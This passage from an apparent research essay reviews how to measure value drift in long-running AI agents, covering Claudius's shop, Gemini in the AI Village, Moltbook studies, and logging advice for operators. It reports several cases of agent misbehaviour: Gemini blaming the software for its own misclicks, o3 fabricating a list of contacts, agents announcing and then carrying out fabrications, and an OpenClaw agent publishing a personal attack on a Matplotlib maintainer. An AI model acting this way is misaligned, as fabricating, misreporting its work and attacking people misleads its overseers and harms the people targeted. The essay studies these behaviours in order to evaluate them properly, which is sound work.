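The most useful control would have been a fork of Claudius from the day Cash started as chief executive. Anthropic could have run the fork in a simulated shop with the same requests but no chief executive. Both copies would have had the same model, instructions, tools and customers, so a difference between them would point to Cash as the cause. The comparison should use several forks and count everything given away, including refunds and credits. Simulated customers would have to continue the conversations.

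Even a clear effect would not show whether Claudius's values had changed or it was just obeying its manager, Cash. Removing Cash from some of the forks after a few weeks would help to distinguish the two. If the discounts came straight back, as they did after Claudius's own announcement, there would be little reason to think its values had drifted.

### Gemini and the broken buttons

During a contest to run merchandise stores in the AI Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product. It was clicking in the wrong places, but it recorded the failures in its memory as software errors and then blamed later misclicks on the software too. It published a "plea for help" as a trapped AI, and the organisers had to intervene.

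The agent's accumulated notes are one possible explanation for its distress. Another is the model itself, since Tekofsky describes Gemini agents as prone to catastrophising. The task was also hard for an agent that clicks inaccurately. The group chat may have contributed too, because false claims spread easily there. When the agent o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, the others accepted it and the group lost more than eight hours. A later model, Gemini 3 Pro, persisted through setbacks without expressing distress, but it had its own memory and different goals, so we can't tell from its behaviour which explanation is right.

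Tekofsky asks whether a fresh Gemini would have developed the same pattern. The organisers could have tested this by giving several copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro an empty memory, the same task and access to the same chat. This fresh-context control would have ruled out most of the alternative explanations. If the copies also misclicked but looked for another way to list the product, the old agent's history would be the likely cause. If they blamed the software within a few hours, two weeks of notes would not be needed to explain the behaviour. Forks of the old agent with only the error notes removed would then show whether those notes were responsible.

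None of this would establish value drift, because the agent had a false belief about its situation. A simple check would be to give the old agent a reliable way to list products, such as a command, and see whether it resumed work.

### Stability and change on Moltbook

Li and colleagues looked for change in a very large number of agents. For each agent with at least ten posts, they converted the posts into vectors that represent their meaning, averaged the vectors for the first and second halves separately, and measured the distance between the two averages. The changes were generally modest and had no common direction. Agents were as likely to move away from the platform's average as towards it.

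The most active agents changed least, which the researchers interpret as greater stability. Noise would produce the same pattern. If an agent's posts scatter around an unchanging average with variance *σ*², and each half contains *k* posts, the expected squared distance between the two averages is

*E*(*distance*²) = 2*σ*²/*k*

An agent with 100 posts would have a tenth of the squared distance of an agent with ten, even if neither had changed. Randomly splitting each agent's posts in half would show how much distance to expect from noise alone. A small trend common to all agents could also go unnoticed. If the shared shift were a tenth as large as each agent's individual random shift, the agents' average alignment with the shared shift would be only about 0.1, where 1 is perfect alignment.

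The tests for outside influence have better baselines. In one, the researchers checked whether an agent's next ten posts resembled its popular earlier posts more than its unpopular ones. They repeated the calculation with the votes shuffled and found practically no difference. In the other, they compared agents' posts before and after the agents commented on something, using random posts from the same day as a control. Commenting had no measurable effect either.

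*The Moltbook Files* (2026), which compares datasets from the platform, cites other work in which agents drifted from their assigned roles and shifted towards content that got upvotes. The results may conflict because an average over all agents can hide a minority that respond, or because an agent can adapt to votes only if its harness shows them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) points out that any person with an agent's API key could post in its name, so an apparent change in an agent may be a change of author. All these measures concern subject matter or style, so they could miss an agent that became less candid while writing about the same topics in the same tone.

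Wilson and colleagues had much more control over their agents. They made SOUL.md read-only so that no agent could rewrite its own personality, and they recorded every compaction. One agent had the default configuration, and each of the other 12 differed from it in personality, model or operating rules. Personality had a large effect on how much the agents wrote. The default agent wrote 92 words per post or comment, compared with 261 for an agent told to explain things and 9 for one told to speak rarely.

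With one agent per condition, smaller differences are hard to interpret. Differences between the default agent and the four agents with other models could also come from the prompt rather than the model, because each session's prompt instructed the default agent to follow its SOUL.md personality but instructed the other four only to engage with the platform. For a study of drift, 13 copies of the default agent would have been more informative, since they would have shown how far identical agents diverge in a week.

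### What one agent's history can establish

A record of a single agent can prove that a behaviour is possible and show how long it lasted. On March 31, 2025, Claudius described a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after noticing that it was April Fool's Day. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode, which passed in about a day and so doesn't count as value drift.

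Such episodes are also a good source of hypotheses. Claudius's notes described an imaginary meeting with Anthropic's security team in which someone explained that the confusion was an April Fool's joke. Experimenters could put similar false memories into forks and measure how long the memories affect behaviour, much as Hall and Nguyen gave new agents the notes of overworked ones.

A rate is much harder to establish. If the only agent observed shows a behaviour, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of similar agents that would do the same runs from 2.5 to 100 percent. In Vending-Bench, two of Sonnet's five runs made no money, and the interval for the share of such runs is still 5 to 85 percent. Tekofsky's team reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. These cases are about 0.06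 percent of the summaries, but that isn't a rate of dishonesty, because most summaries probably concern moments when there was nothing to fabricate, and the agents also made many false claims without expressing any such intention.

Andon Labs let four models each run a radio station for six months. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that four entirely different personalities emerged from identical starting conditions. With only one station per model, the comparison can't show whether the differences came from the models or from chance events early in each station's history.

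Incident reports are even less informative about rates. The reports OpenAI published in 2026 describe cases of misbehaviour but omit the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. Ten incidents could come from a thousand runs or from ten million. An increase in incidents over time could also mean that agents were doing more work or that the company was looking harder for misbehaviour.

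The cause of an incident can also be uncertain. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the software library Matplotlib, after the agent's proposed code was rejected. The AI Incident Database page *Scott Shambaugh* lists the underlying model as unidentified. The operator later said anonymously that he had switched between several models, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The attack could therefore reflect the agent's accumulated files, the model in use that day, or how that model interpreted files written by another model.

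*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) tested changing an agent's model while keeping its files the same. For some pairs of models, the agent's compliance decisions changed more than they did when the same model was reloaded, but not for others. The agents' statements suggested that their identity persisted in every condition, but their actions showed significant drift in some. So an operator who changes the model can't assume that the files will keep the agent's behaviour stable, and asking the agent is a poor way to check.

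### Simulated rates in *Agent Drift*

The best-known precise figures for drift come from simulations, not real agents. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, reports that across 847 simulated workflows, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and task success fell from 87.3 to 50.6 percent in systems that had drifted. Rath calls the performance losses "projected". The limitations section is easy to misread because it refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observation windows of up to 18 months, but the methods section makes clear that the workflows and the time periods were both simulated.

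The rates therefore reflect the simulation's assumptions, and it is a mistake to quote them as observations of deployed agents. Some of the reported harms are also partly built into the definition of drift. Rath's stability index includes the rate of human intervention and the level of agreement between agents, and systems with a low index are then reported to need three times as many human interventions and have six times as many conflicts between agents. Even with real data, we could learn little from that comparison about what drift causes.

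### What an operator could log

An operator who has no plans for an experiment can still keep records that make one possible later:

| What to record | What it would help to determine |
| --- | --- |
| Model version, settings and harness version for every call | Whether something outside the agent's history changed |
| Every version of the memory and instruction files, and who or what made each edit | When a change entered the memory, and whether the agent wrote it |
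| Every occasion for a behaviour, such as a request for a discount, as well as every occurrence | The rate |
| Everything in the agent's context for a random sample of decisions | How an earlier or later agent would act in the same situation |
| A snapshot on day one, every month, and before each upgrade or reset | Whether the agent has moved from its starting point |
| Staff interventions and anything people do in the agent's name | Which actions were the agent's own |
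| Every agent started, reset or shut down, with the reason | How much the loss of some agents distorts the average |

Most of this takes little work. OpenClaw's memory files are plain text, so ordinary version control can store every edit. *ASTELD* reports that OpenClaw also stores passwords and access keys as plain text, so the snapshots should leave these out. Recording where an edit came from takes more work, but it matters because a note may have passed through several summaries. Ding and colleagues define an item's provenance as its source, its timestamp and the transformation that produced it. They also find that research on agent memory concentrates on storing and retrieving information, and much less on recovering from errors.

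The system in *Springdrift* (2026) ran for 23 days, 19 of them in operation, and its open-source logs are detailed enough to reconstruct individual decisions. Its developers still call the evidence limited and ask for comparisons between several instances and for tests that remove one component at a time. Researchers can also load logged sessions into new agents and test how those agents respond, if the people who donate them first remove private information. *ContextEcho* includes a public collection of 57 long coding sessions from 29 donors, though its own comparison of models rests mainly on one of them.

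Only the regular test requires extra computation. Each month, the operator of an office agent could give the probe battery to forks of the current agent and of the day-one snapshot, producing 400 answers, or 200 pairs. By the earlier calculation for paired answers, detecting a sudden 5-point drop in candour would take about 840 pairs, or between four and five months of testing. Operators with several agents can also randomise the order in which the agents receive upgrades, as with memory introduced in waves, with almost no extra resources.
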